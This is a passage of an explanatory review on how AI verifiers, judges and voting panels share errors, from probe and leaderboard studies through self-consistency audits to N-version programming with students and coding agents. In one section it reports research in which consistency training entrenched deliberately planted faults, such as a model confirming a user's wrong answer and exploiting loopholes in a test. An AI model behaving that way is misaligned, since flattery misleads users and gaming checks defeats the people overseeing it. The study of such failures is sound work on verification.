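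Reading the activations reduced false agreement but didn't make the errors more independent. Across all five datasets, the two text outputs accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for the two mass-mean probes. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes being more accurate. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the extra overlap from correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they had labelled examples to learn from and the text outputs did not.

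### Models from different families

A common precaution is to choose a verifier from a different model family. In this study, doing so made the models' errors less correlated but hardly reduced the number they shared.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
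| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The formula shows why a small loss of accuracy can cancel the whole benefit of a more diverse pair. Two probes that each accept 20% of false claims have a false agreement of 9.8% if their correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% if it is 0.26. If the less correlated probes each accept 23% of false claims instead, their false agreement rises to 9.9%.

Two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without those two models, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. Mass-mean probes still showed a gain of about one percentage point, but the gain was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

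False agreement varied far more between individual pairs than between families, ranging from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. On the questions about passages, the pair with the least correlated errors had 12.8% false agreement, compared with 6.3% for the best pair, because the models in the first pair were less accurate. A team choosing a second verifier would learn more by measuring its accuracy on the task and the errors it shares with the first verifier than by checking who made it.

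### Looking for the errors that leave no contradiction

The minimum shows that shared errors exist but doesn't locate the shared flips. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on the two models' activations to rank claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. They scored the detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct agreement, so guessing scores 0.5.

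With mass-mean probes, the detector scored 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on but 0.64 on new ones. When it had trained only on the other datasets, 40% of the claims it ranked as most suspicious among the common misconceptions were shared errors, compared with 36% expected in a random selection. For a few pairs of models, the transferred detector did much worse than guessing, so reviewers who followed its ranking would have checked the wrong claims.

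A version of the detector trained on one model's activations did at least as well as the version trained on both, and logistic probes trained only to predict truth scored 0.90. Shared errors therefore don't seem to have a signature that appears only when two models are read together. A more accurate verifier is better at finding them, but training one requires labelled claims from the same kind of task.

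### Why a more consistent model can leave a weaker trace

Suppose a developer trains the two models in the 100-pair example until they never contradict themselves. In each of the 6 double-acceptance pairs, they must then reject one of the claims. If they learn to reject the false one, shared errors fall from 10 to 4. If they learn to reject the true one, all 10 shared errors remain, but 6 become flips. Double acceptances fall to zero either way, so the check can't show whether the training helped.

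Gorbett and colleagues saw signs of this in their probes. On the questions about passages, they trained some mass-mean probes on one claim of each pair and others on both claims. Double acceptances made up 20% of false agreement with the probes trained on one claim and 5% with those trained on both, while the share of flips rose from 50% to 73%. Most other comparisons also showed weaker traces after training on both claims, although the traces became slightly stronger for mass-mean probes on the film reviews.

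Models can also repeat a mistake each time they answer the same question. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller models did, but about as many that stayed the same. A detector that looks for variation between answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the constant ones, where 0.5 is chance. A second model can help detect the constant errors, since Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one.

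Some researchers want to train models directly for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that several persistent failures, including confident wrong answers, arise because developers train and evaluate each output separately. Liao and colleagues cut one judge's rate of inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5% by training its verdict on the whole list of rules to match its verdicts on separate rules. But they say it would have been equally valid to train the separate verdicts to match the overall one. The goal was to make the verdicts agree, and agreement doesn't determine which verdict was right.

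Consistency training can reinforce a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this happens when training rewards a model for matching its own most common answer. If that answer is wrong, each round makes it more common.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency methods on models that they had deliberately given faults. One fault was confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, which in a verifier would be a false acceptance. Depending on the method, training reduced this fault in only 12% to 42% of runs and more often made it worse. The same methods generally reduced some other faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a test. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training tends to remove unstable behaviour and strengthen stable behaviour, whether right or wrong.

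Passing a consistency check is therefore not evidence that a verifier's verdicts are true. A verifier that got every claim backwards would never contradict itself on a complement pair. The best evidence that consistency is a sign of accuracy comes from Paleka and colleagues, who found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. They note that this is partly because better models are better at both. When they adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, its accuracy didn't reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster who gives every event a 50% chance passes the negation check.

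## Shared mistakes measured against answer keys

An answer key is a set of cases with answers that researchers treat as true for scoring. It can expose shared errors that leave no contradiction, because a case that two models both get wrong counts against both, even when their answers are consistent. Researchers who scored many models against the same key found far more shared errors than independent mistakes would produce. It is less clear how much of the excess comes from similarity between the models, because hard questions and mistakes in the key also make models appear to fail together.

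### How often two wrong models agree

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that hold many models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. The models were from roughly the same generation as Llama 3 and GPT-4o.

For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but the models matched 60% of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, random picks would match 12.7% of the time, but the models matched 42.3% of the time.

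Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even two unrelated models might choose the same one more often than random picks would. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores that some questions are harder. Comparing pairs of models with one another is therefore more informative than comparing them with chance. On the Hugging Face questions, the match rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture, with the other features held constant. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5 points if the other model was of average accuracy.

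The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own on 450 of the 1,800 combinations. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the two models' differences from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. These ratings are subjective, as the researchers note, so two models that both rate a candidate higher than the humans did may be applying a different standard.

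### A measure that corrects for accuracy

Goel and colleagues proposed a measure that uses all the questions instead of only those that both models miss. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. CAPA is 0 if the real models agree exactly that often, positive if they agree more often and negative if they agree less often. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ on questions with m options,

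chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

The first term covers questions that both models get right. The second covers questions on which both happen to choose the same wrong option.

The correction matters because accurate models agree mostly because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. Their chance agreement is 81.3%, compared with 33.3% for two models that are each right half the time. If both pairs agree on 88% of questions, CAPA is 0.36 for the accurate pair and 0.82 for the other. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has two options. In the earlier example of 100 claims, the verifier and comparator agreed on 92% and chance agreement was 82%, so CAPA is 0.56.

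The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would match if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. Each model's accuracy is the average probability it gives to the right option. Two models that are almost evenly split between the same two options therefore count as similar even if their top choices differ.

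Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare 130 models from about the generation of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, again on questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests they used. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding, but the two studies drew on the same leaderboard, so only Kim and colleagues' other data provide separate confirmation.

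Hard questions and tempting wrong options raise CAPA even for unrelated models, because its chance agreement assumes that independent models make mistakes on random questions and spread them evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend, but they call this analysis preliminary.

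### Judges that favour similar models

Similarity between models distorts scores when a model replaces the answer key. Kim and colleagues measured this by counting each model's answer as right if it matched a judge model's answer. Models less accurate than the judge scored too high because they received credit for every wrong answer they shared with it. More accurate models lost credit whenever they were right and the judge was wrong, so they scored too low. The inflation was often largest for models from the judge's developer.

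Goel and colleagues had 39 models answer 8,707 questions in their own words, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the official answer. The same models also answered the questions as multiple choice, which gave the researchers each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as right, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

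Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles accurate models and should give them high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Proving that similarity causes the favouritism would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

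### Nine judges worth about two votes

People often try to reduce one judge's bias by adding more judges and taking the majority verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured how much this helps. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A fact verifier does a similar task when it compares a claim with a source. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as the right answer. The panel included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results reflect models from 2024 and 2025.

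Each judge was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every two judges and found an average, φ, of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes for a panel of k judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Nine judges would count as nine votes if their errors were independent (φ = 0), and as one vote if they always erred together (φ = 1). As a panel grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Adding a hundred more judges of the same kind would add less than half a vote.

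The formula describes how much the judges' errors average out, but it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority verdict. Kohli therefore simulated a panel in which each judge kept its own tendencies to make particular mistakes but erred independently of the others. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, while the real one was right 72% of the time, hardly better than its best member. The results were similar on three other tasks.

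| Task | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On three of the four tasks, a user would have done better with the best judge alone, although identifying that judge requires an answer key. Using judges from different developers helped little. The two judges with the most correlated errors on the first set came from Anthropic and Google, and a panel of the best judge from each developer had 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering reduced the full panel's effective votes to 1.94. The Dawid-Skene method, which weights judges by their estimated accuracy,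 was right on 70.7% of the first set, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

Unanimous verdicts were still more likely to be right. All nine judges agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and their verdict was right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% for the majority verdict on the other pairs. But all nine gave the same wrong label on 29 pairs. If judges this accurate made errors independently, only about one in 5,000 of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

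### Separating similarity from difficulty

Hard items can make even unrelated judges fail together, so Kohli needed a measure of difficulty that didn't depend on the models. Kohli used the 100 human labels, assuming that items are harder when people disagree about them more, and sorted the items into three groups by the amount of disagreement. Kohli then estimated each judge's error rates separately in each group, so the simulated judges made more mistakes on disputed items but still erred independently within each group. The 94% prediction already includes this adjustment, which explained only 6.8% of the gap between the simulated panel and the real one. With ten groups instead of three, it explained 13.5%.

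In a second test, Kohli randomly shuffled each judge's real errors among the items within each difficulty group. This keeps every judge's error rate and the effect of the group's difficulty but breaks any other link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to about 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles produced a value close to the original.

These controls depend on how well difficulty is measured. If an item is easy for people but hard for every model, Kohli's method attributes the shared errors to similarity between the judges. Whether the cause is difficulty or similarity matters to someone hoping to fix the problem with a different mix of models, but not to someone who relies on the panel, which is wrong either way. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, so human ambiguity can't be the main explanation.

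Human labels show why effective votes need this kind of control. When Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item, they were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the task. Each item's labels were drawn independently of one another, so the shortfall from ten came entirely from some items being harder than others.

### A larger panel that beat its best judge

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon obtained a similar correlation but a better result with a panel of 21 judges. They formed the panel by giving three different prompts to each of seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemma 3, which date from 2024 and 2025. The judges read 12,726 artificial product descriptions and decided whether each one supported, contradicted or left open a claimed property, such as a colour.

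The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between two prompts for the same model and 0.34 between different models. The panel was still right on 95.2% of cases, compared with 92.1% for its best judge, so a panel can be worth using even when it is equivalent to only a few independent judges. Panels of three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for panels of one model with three prompts.

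However, the panel helped produce the labels that the team used to score it. A program had created each description with an intended label, and the team accepted that label without a human check if most of the panel agreed with it. This happened in 88.9% of cases, and an expert settled the rest. A mistake that most of the judges shared with the program would therefore count as a correct answer, which hides some of the panel's shared errors and makes it look more accurate than it is.

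To see how often this happened, an expert checked 400 of the accepted cases and overturned 12. None of the 12 came from the 100 cases on which all 21 judges had agreed. A second expert, who could not see the first one's labels, would have overturned 5, again none of them unanimous. This is good evidence that unanimous verdicts were reliable on these product descriptions, although both experts were researchers on the project and finding no errors in 100 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%. People have less room to disagree about these descriptions than about Kohli's sentence pairs.

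### Asking one model many times

The model most similar to a verifier is the verifier itself. Developers often ask a model the same question many times and treat the share of matching answers as a sign of confidence. Ding audited this practice using 265,000 answers that 53 students in a graduate computer science course collected from three models in OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 family. In each run, a student asked a model the same question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers.

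In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding examined, the most common answer was more likely to be right when more of the answers agreed. However, the correlations ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59, and the relationship was weakest for the largest model. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of runs. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of those runs, compared with 52% of all runs, so trusting only the high-agreement answers would have helped very little.

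Many of these errors recurred no matter who asked the question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got a wrong answer with high agreement. Some of the agreement depended on the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of them.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of those, about twice as many as expected from how often each model chose each letter. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the excess was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7. The samples are too small to establish how often the two companies' models share errors. The main audit also does not cover models trained to reason at length before answering.

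Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to find out why a model's wrong answers agree so often. They took the runs in which the most common answer was wrong and compared them with a simulation. For each question, they used the other runs to estimate how often the model gave each possible answer, then drew 50 independent answers with those frequencies and measured how well those answers agreed.

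The simulation reproduced between 81% and 93% of the agreement observed on GPQA. A simpler version, which spread wrong answers evenly over the wrong options, reproduced much less. On most GPQA questions, then, a model's wrong answers agree because it is more likely to give one wrong answer than the others, and each new attempt is another draw from the same distribution. Asking 50 times gives a precise estimate of which answer is most likely but does not explain why, and Zhang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

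On AIME, the simulation reproduced only 59% to 78% of the agreement. Differences between runs could account for the rest, since each student wrote their own prompts. The researchers also tested five newer open models from the Qwen and Gemma families with one fixed prompt, and the simulation reproduced nearly all of their agreement on both tests. These runs differed from the GPT-4.1 runs in both model family and procedure, so the comparison can't show which made the difference.

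### Judges that repeat each other's confident errors

Rao and Callison-Burch tested the most recent models in this group of studies, in September and October 2026. Two of their five judges, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The other three were the language models GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 items, each consisting of a piece of work and one criterion, such as the grammar of a learner's essay. The items formed nine sets, each with human judgments.

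On all seven sets that used graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On ratings of AI assistants' replies, for example, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between a judge and the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This pattern alone doesn't prove that the judges share errors, because if the labels are noisy, every judge will agree with them less than with another careful judge. Individual human raters also differed from one another. On four of the six graded sets with several raters, the judges matched the labels better than a typical rater matched the other raters.

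Rao and Callison-Burch then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven graded sets, 84 in all, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with an expected 50%. The expected rate is based on how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label, so it accounts for general habits such as harsh grading. For the Decider's most confident errors, 87% of the verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

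These percentages probably overstate how often the judges share a mistake, because the label may be doubtful when a very confident judge contradicts it. On the sets with several raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. A fairer comparison uses all of Jev's errors. In that comparison, the language models still repeated Jev's answer more often than expected on every graded set, by 19 to 34 percentage points on six sets and by 9 on the seventh.

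The human raters had also followed each benchmark's original guidelines, while the judges read versions that the researchers had written. People gave the learners' essays one of the two highest grades 36% of the time, but Jev and the language models each did so no more than about 4% of the time. Perhaps the raters knew a convention that nobody had told the judges. Shared training could also be a cause, and the Decider is documented to have learned partly from labels produced by a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna. Rao and Callison-Burch say their data cannot separate these explanations.

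Whatever the cause, the overlap limits how much a second judge can improve accuracy. The researchers simulated a system in which a decision model settles cases when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to one of the three language models. The system cut costs, but its accuracy was never more than 2.7 percentage points above that of the best single judge, even when they chose the threshold on the test items.

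### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement was still a sign of accuracy in Kohli's and Ding's data. Ding also found that it can save money, because a system that stopped asking once the answers clearly agreed needed about 20 attempts per question instead of 50 and made no more mistakes. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report the strongest figure in agreement's favour: two models were right on 98.7% of the claims they settled together. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore.

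GauntletScore checks whether a document supports a claim. It runs every claim through two commercial decision models and accepts the claim if both classify it as supported with high confidence. Otherwise, it uses a third model. Hobbs and Hinson tested the system once, with its rules fixed in advance, on 29,320 human-labeled claims. The first two models settled 5,911 of these (20%), and their verdict matched the human label on 5,837.

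The 98.7% therefore applies only to claims that both models confidently accepted. All 74 errors are false acceptances, and the figure doesn't measure how well the models recognise unsupported claims. Alone, each of the two models caught only about 66% of the unsupported claims, averaged over the test's 11 datasets. Their agreement was also less reliable on contested claims. They jointly overruled the third model in 175 cases and were right in 144 (82%).

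A system that accepted every claim would have scored 78% on this test, because 78% of the claims were supported. Selecting claims by the two models' joint confidence cut the share of unsupported claims from 22% overall to 1.3% in the settled group. An easy mix of datasets could explain only part of this drop, since even the dataset with the lowest share of unsupported claims had 8%. The selection did not use the labels, so a company could apply the same rule to new claims.

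Among answers with high agreement, about 1% were wrong in Hobbs and Hinson's settled group, 9% in Kohli's unanimous group and 48% in GPT-4.1's runs on GPQA. The groups differ in difficulty, models and how much agreement they required. A team that wants to rely on agreement has to measure how often agreed answers are wrong in labelled cases like its own, because an error rate from one task can be badly wrong for another.

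### When the key is wrong

Mistakes in an answer key can also make verifiers appear to share errors. Suppose two verifiers each judge 1,000 claims as true or false, and each makes independent errors on 5% of them. The key has the wrong answer for 40 of the claims. Both verifiers answer about 36 of those 40 correctly but are marked wrong. They are both actually wrong on about 2 of the other 960 claims. Each verifier therefore appears to make 86 errors, 38 of them shared, when only about 7 shared errors would be expected if the apparent errors were independent. The apparent error correlation is 0.40, even though the verifiers' true errors are independent.

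The effect is much smaller for less accurate verifiers. If each verifier erred on 30% of the claims, the same key would produce a correlation of only 0.03. A few wrong labels therefore can't explain most of the correlation that Kohli found, because those judges were wrong about a third of the time. But as models improve, mistakes in the key make up a growing share of their apparent errors. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models tend to err alike.

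Ambiguous cases have a similar effect. Of the 51 sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On 22 of the 51, the "right" answer had fewer than half of the 100 human votes. Ding found a GPQA question whose official answer is B, but GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered D. Either four models from two companies share a mistake or the key is wrong, and someone would have to work through the science to find out which.

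Even how a label is rounded can decide whether a judge appears to be wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's set of learners' essays, the average human rating fell exactly halfway between two grades for 47% of the labels, and the researchers rounded up. Against those labels, the Decider graded almost half a level too low on average. If they had rounded down, the same verdicts would have shown almost no difference.

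## Experiments with independently written programs

Most computer programs have one right output for each input, so researchers studying the errors that programs share have less doubt about which outputs are wrong. They began these studies in the 1980s, when engineers hoped that separately written programs could catch one another's mistakes.

In *N-version programming*, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. A computer then runs every version on each input and takes the majority output as correct. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to Charles Babbage, who wrote in 1837 that if two different ways of computing a formula agree, "we may then be quite secure of the accuracy of them all". Avizienis's group at UCLA began developing the method in 1975.

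The case for voting depends on the versions failing independently. Suppose three versions each fail on a fraction p = 1/1,000 of inputs. If the failures are independent, two or more versions fail on the same input with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about three in a million. If the versions always fail together, that probability is one in 1,000, and the two extra programs don't improve reliability.

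Some engineers also proposed using the method to test software. Working out the correct output for thousands of tests is laborious, so they suggested running two versions on the same tests and assuming that both were right whenever they agreed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson pointed out in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that two earlier experiments had done this. Neither experiment checked the matching outputs by other means, so a mistake common to both versions could have gone unnoticed.

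### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read up to 100 points from a simulated radar, checked 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

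The students could consult books but not one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each program, because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. Each version produced 241 true-or-false results per input, and it failed on an input if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a separate reference program. Even by this strict standard, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, or about 1%. But on 1,255 inputs, more than one version failed.

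| Versions failing on the same input | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Versions would sometimes fail on the same input by chance. If failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on an input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fails (the product of the 27 success rates) and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), this predicts about 127 such inputs, a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson calculated a gap of 100.51 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

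The table of shared failures contains some extreme pairs. One Virginia student's program failed on 323 inputs, and one program from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in total, so if the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

### Why the versions failed together

The researchers traced the failures to 45 faults in the programs' code, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one case, several students had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these angles, which caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program failed every time the second did.

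Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification required programs to compare numbers to only six significant digits, and the cosines then gave a different answer in borderline cases. This fault caused only eight cases in which more than one program failed on the same input.

Programs can also fail on the same input without containing the same fault. Knight and Leveson later reported that many coincident failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. All these faults had in common was that the same unusual inputs triggered them.

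A theory from the same period explains why such coincidences are likely even when programmers never communicate. It uses a "difficulty function", which Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, define as the likelihood that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. They measured it with more than 6,000 programs written to one specification. Call this likelihood θ. Two programs chosen independently both fail on a particular input with probability θ², and averaging over all inputs gives

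rate of coincident failure = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. Variation in difficulty also made two unrelated models share errors in the earlier example of ten hard claims.

### How far to trust the reference program

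Knight and Leveson called their reference the gold program. They could not check a million outputs by hand, so the whole experiment depended on this program being right. Unlike the students' programs, it came from an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, where researchers had written it in Fortran and run it on several million test cases. The Virginia team translated it into Pascal and then reviewed the code in detail.

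The researchers conceded that all 28 programs might share an undetected fault. They argued that this would strengthen their conclusion, because it would add to the coincident failures they had already found. That is true of a fault in all 28, but other mistakes in the gold program could have produced false coincidences. If only the gold program were wrong on some input, all 27 versions would appear to fail there together. If the gold program shared a mistake with most of the versions, the few correct ones would appear to fail together.

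The results rule out the first of these possibilities, since no more than eight versions ever differed from the gold program on the same input. The second is unlikely, because the six versions that never differed from it would have had to share every such mistake. The list of 45 faults is even better evidence, because a program that takes a coordinate from the wrong point, as one student's did, is wrong regardless of what any other program outputs.

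### The critics and the reply

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the experiment had not tested their method. Avizienis wrote that its results reflected only "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". He complained that the paper documented no rules for isolating the programmers and no protocol for communicating with them. He and his former students also argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the program was too small to allow much diversity.

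Knight and Leveson answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after they first presented their results. They had described the isolation rules in their original paper, and some of the programmers worked 3,000 miles apart. The students did their own testing first, and the 200 tests only determined which programs entered the experiment. The average program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the UCLA experiments, although they acknowledged that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

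The critics' own evidence was weaker than it first appeared. In a UCLA study of six programs, the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one pair of identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't measure how often programs fail together, and that the UCLA team had not tested for independence. The UCLA specification had also dictated many of the algorithms. The team had looked for faults by comparing the programs' results, which can't reveal a mistake shared by every program.

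Agreement between programs could still be a sign of correctness if programs that fail on the same input give different wrong outputs, because a comparison would then expose the failure. Knight and Leveson repeated the voting separately for each of the 241 results, and the outcome did not change. Each result is true or false, so two programs that both get it wrong must agree.

The reply does not settle whether a more disciplined process would make failures less correlated. That would take a controlled comparison. The closest evidence comes from a NASA project, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which four universities produced 20 programs. According to Knight and Leveson, the programs' failures were still not independent, even though the project's development method closely resembled that of the UCLA study and one of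 their critics took part.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

The amount of work was always an obstacle to N-version programming, since five versions take roughly five times the work of one. AI models can now write extra versions with little human effort. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original anti-missile specification to AI coding agents, which are systems that use a language model to write, run and correct code. They combined five agent products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

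The researchers wrote a new reference program in Python and checked it with 82 tests of the specification's known boundary cases. They then ran the agents' programs on a million random inputs. Although 27 programs never differed from the reference, two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

Varying the language hardly reduced shared failures. Two or more Python programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the counts for Rust and Pascal were also 419. All of these inputs are among the 429, so on at least 399 of them, two or more programs failed in every language. Changing the agent made only a modest difference. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

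Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger, so a program may wrongly conclude that the points don't fit. The right answer follows from geometry, so these failures are errors even if someone doubts the reference program.

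Failures on two other conditions are harder to classify. The specification doesn't make clear whether programs should measure the inside angle formed by three points or the rest of the full turn. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but it can change the result when programs compare rounded numbers. The reference program used the inside angle, and some programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro used the other. Their failures are disagreements with the reference, but whether they are also errors depends on how the specification should be read.

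Programs with matching failures may still have slightly different faults. *A model of fault experiences for a single functionality program* (2026), also from Shape of Code, reran some of the agents' programs on new random inputs. A Rust program from Claude Code and a Pascal program from Codex had each failed 421 times in the original run. They failed 432 and 431 times on one new set of a million inputs, and 374 and 372 times on another. A shared mistake explains most of these failures, but a few inputs evidently caused only one of the programs to fail.

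### Twelve models and 224 problems

To test whether the pattern holds beyond a single specification, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, wrote solutions in five languages under three prompting strategies: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request for an unconventional solution.

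The correct outputs came from solutions written by people. GPT-5-mini, which was not among the twelve models, helped write the test inputs, so it could affect which mistakes the tests exposed but not which outputs counted as correct. The researchers checked each set of tests against three human solutions and excluded problems with more than one valid output.

The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests, then compared every pair of faulty programs for the same problem. If one program fails F₁ of T tests, another fails F₂, and their failures are independent, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The formula assumes that all tests are equally hard, so differences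 in difficulty probably explain some of the excess. Separating edge cases from ordinary tests only partly corrects for this.

The team also simulated majority votes by three programs. They compared the improvement over a single program with the improvement they would have seen if the programs had failed independently.

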